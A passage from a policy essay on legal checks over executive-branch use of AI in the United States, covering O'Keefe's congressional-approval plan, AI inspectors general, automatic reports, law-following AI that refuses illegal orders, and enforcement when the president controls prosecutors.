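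None of the proposals appears to restrict how the executive branch uses AI, and the FRONTIER Act excludes "lawful activity of the Federal Government" from its definition of catastrophic risk. Congress would need other laws to limit an automated executive.

The simplest legal limits would ban particular uses, such as tracking people's movements without a warrant or letting AI decide whom to prosecute. A clear ban gives employees and contractors a firm reason to refuse. But legislators have to foresee each use, and the executive branch's own lawyers interpret the wording first. Secret violations are also hard to challenge. In 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed a lawsuit against a surveillance law because the people who sued could not prove that the government was likely to intercept their messages.

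O'Keefe (2026), in *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, proposes that if a few AI systems could do nearly all of a government department's work, Congress should have to approve them. This would avoid the need to write every rule in advance. The Senate already has to confirm department heads, and he argues that the design of such systems would matter at least as much as the choice of head.

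O'Keefe's plan would work as follows:

1. Congress lists the areas where AI could most endanger constitutional government. He suggests criminal investigations, prosecutions, domestic intelligence and military deployments inside the country.
2. AI becomes illegal in those areas unless Congress has approved the system. Agencies may still develop and test systems there, and may use narrow tools that are unlikely to replace many civil servants.
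3. To use anything else, the president sends Congress a description of the system, its test results, its safeguards, the people who may operate it and the changes that they may make.
4. The two sides negotiate, and Congress passes an ordinary law approving that system and no other.
5. Employees who knowingly use an unapproved system, and companies that knowingly help them, face civil and criminal penalties.

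His example is a system that combines purchased data, camera footage and tax or mortgage records to find possible crimes, then obtains warrants and recommends people for prosecution. Such a system might catch thousands of criminals, but it would also make selective prosecution easier. Congress could insist on a safeguard, such as a regular report on whom the system had searched for.

The plan's great advantage is that congressional inaction would restrain the executive branch. A divided Congress cannot end a national emergency that the president wants to keep, but under O'Keefe's plan an AI system would stay switched off unless Congress approved it. Once Congress had approved a system, however, the president could veto a later ban. An expiry date in each approval would fix this, and O'Keefe recommends such dates for the riskiest systems.

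O'Keefe takes seriously the objection that a gridlocked Congress with little technical knowledge could delay or stop the government's use of good tools. He would give Congress a new Congressional AI Research Office, with expert staff for each party. He also points out that early Congresses set the exact number of troops and their daily rations. The government was much smaller then, but Congress still makes detailed decisions about major weapons.

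Two exceptions could leave the rule with little effect, because an agency might describe a nationwide system as a test or call a tool narrow because it did only one job. The model that scores asylum applications in Rozenshtein's example does only one job, yet it could move control over thousands of decisions to the White House. A definition based on the number of people affected would cover such a model more reliably. The plan also offers little protection when the president's party controls both chambers of Congress and approves whatever the White House requests, although members would still have to vote in public and voters would know whom to blame.

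### Inspectors general and automatic reports

Somebody also needs to watch what officials do with an approved system. Inspectors general audit and investigate federal agencies from within, and Congress sometimes creates one for a special task, as it did in 2008 for the reconstruction of Afghanistan. A specialist inspector general for AI could employ engineers, examine systems in several departments and trace abuses that no single department could see, such as tax audits of a president's enemies that rely on police data.

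Such an inspector could publish findings but could not order an agency to stop. The Secretary of Defense can block some investigations by that department's inspector on national-security grounds. The greatest weakness is that the president could dismiss the inspector, as Trump dismissed others in 2025. Congress would find it hard to prevent such a dismissal after the Supreme Court's June ruling on agency heads.

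Congress could put the inspector in its own research office instead, where the president could not dismiss anyone. But it could not give that office power to enforce the law, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1986 that Congress may not assign executive work to an official whom it can remove. An inspector who is independent of the president therefore probably cannot also have the power to give orders.

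Automatic reports would make Congress less dependent on any one official. O'Keefe suggests that other AI systems might write some of the reports that Congress requires. A system that scored asylum claims could send a committee its approval rate each day and a notice whenever officials changed the required score. If the executive branch switched the reports off, the committee would notice the next morning that none had arrived.

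The reports would contain only what their designers told the system to include. A government could classify the important parts, or bury a change among thousands of routine notices. A committee whose chairman supported the president might ignore the reports. Sending copies to the minority party and federal auditors would make them harder to ignore. Publishing them would help further, at least where this would not teach a system's targets how to evade it.

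### Law-following AI

Bans, inspectors and reports depend on people who act before a system goes into use or after an abuse begins. Law-following AI would put a check inside the system. Developers would train it to refuse illegal instructions, even from the government that owns it. If an official ordered it to delete records that a court had told the agency to keep, the system would decline, state its reason and perhaps inform a lawyer or an inspector. It would do part of what Johnnie Walters did as IRS commissioner when he refused to investigate Nixon's enemies.

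Somebody has to tell the system what the law is, and each candidate has drawbacks:

- **The executive branch's lawyers** know the work and can answer quickly, but they serve the president. In 2002 Justice Department lawyers advised the CIA that it could legally waterboard prisoners, and the department later withdrew that advice. An AI system that followed its opinions would have helped.
- **The courts** are independent, but they usually rule after the event, and many questions about secret programmes never reach them.
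- **The developer** could train the system to judge for itself. Private employees would then have great influence over how the government understands the law, which is close to what Hegseth accused Anthropic of wanting.

In the United States, an executive order from February 2025 gives the president and the attorney general the authority to interpret the law for the whole executive branch. If an agency built an AI system to follow the law as that order describes it, the system would carry out an action if the president simply declared it legal.

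Under a more modest version, the AI would refuse only clearly illegal orders, such as an order to defy a court or shoot peaceful protesters. Soldiers have a similar duty to disobey. Doubtful orders would go to a named human official, who would have to sign them and could later face prosecution for doing so. This would preserve some of the personal responsibility that automation removes and reduce how often the system wrongly refused a lawful order in an emergency.

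Even an AI that followed the law perfectly could be used for abuses that are legal. O'Keefe, who has argued for law-following AI, concedes that the law always has gaps and that clever AI systems will be good at finding them. Partly for this reason, he wants Congress to examine a system's general character before approving it, as senators do with a nominee. The system may also fail to recognise an illegal plan if each copy sees only a small part of it, as in Boaz Barak's example of the tax audits.

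A statute that requires government AI to refuse illegal orders should also protect the companies that train it to refuse them. Otherwise a regulator could label those refusals an "autonomy risk" and punish the companies.

### When the president controls the enforcer

Most of these laws rely on the Justice Department to punish violations, and the president can dismiss the attorney general. A president who ordered an agency to use an unapproved system could also order prosecutors not to bring charges. Employees and contractors might still hesitate to obey, because federal prosecutors usually have five years to bring charges. A new president could take office in that time, and prosecutors could then charge them unless the previous president had pardoned them.

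Congress can reduce the problem by giving other people the right to enforce the law. The FRONTIER Act does this for developers, who could sue if officials restricted a model without following the Act's procedure. O'Keefe's plan has no equivalent for citizens. Congress could add one by letting anyone affected by an unapproved system sue for a fixed sum without proving a financial loss.

A statute could also forbid courts to accept evidence from an unapproved AI system. US wiretapping law already has such a rule for illegally intercepted telephone calls. Defence lawyers would then enforce the ban in ordinary trials, even if the attorney general did not want to enforce it, and prosecutors would have a reason to ask where their evidence came from. The rule would not protect people whom the government watched or threatened but never took to court.
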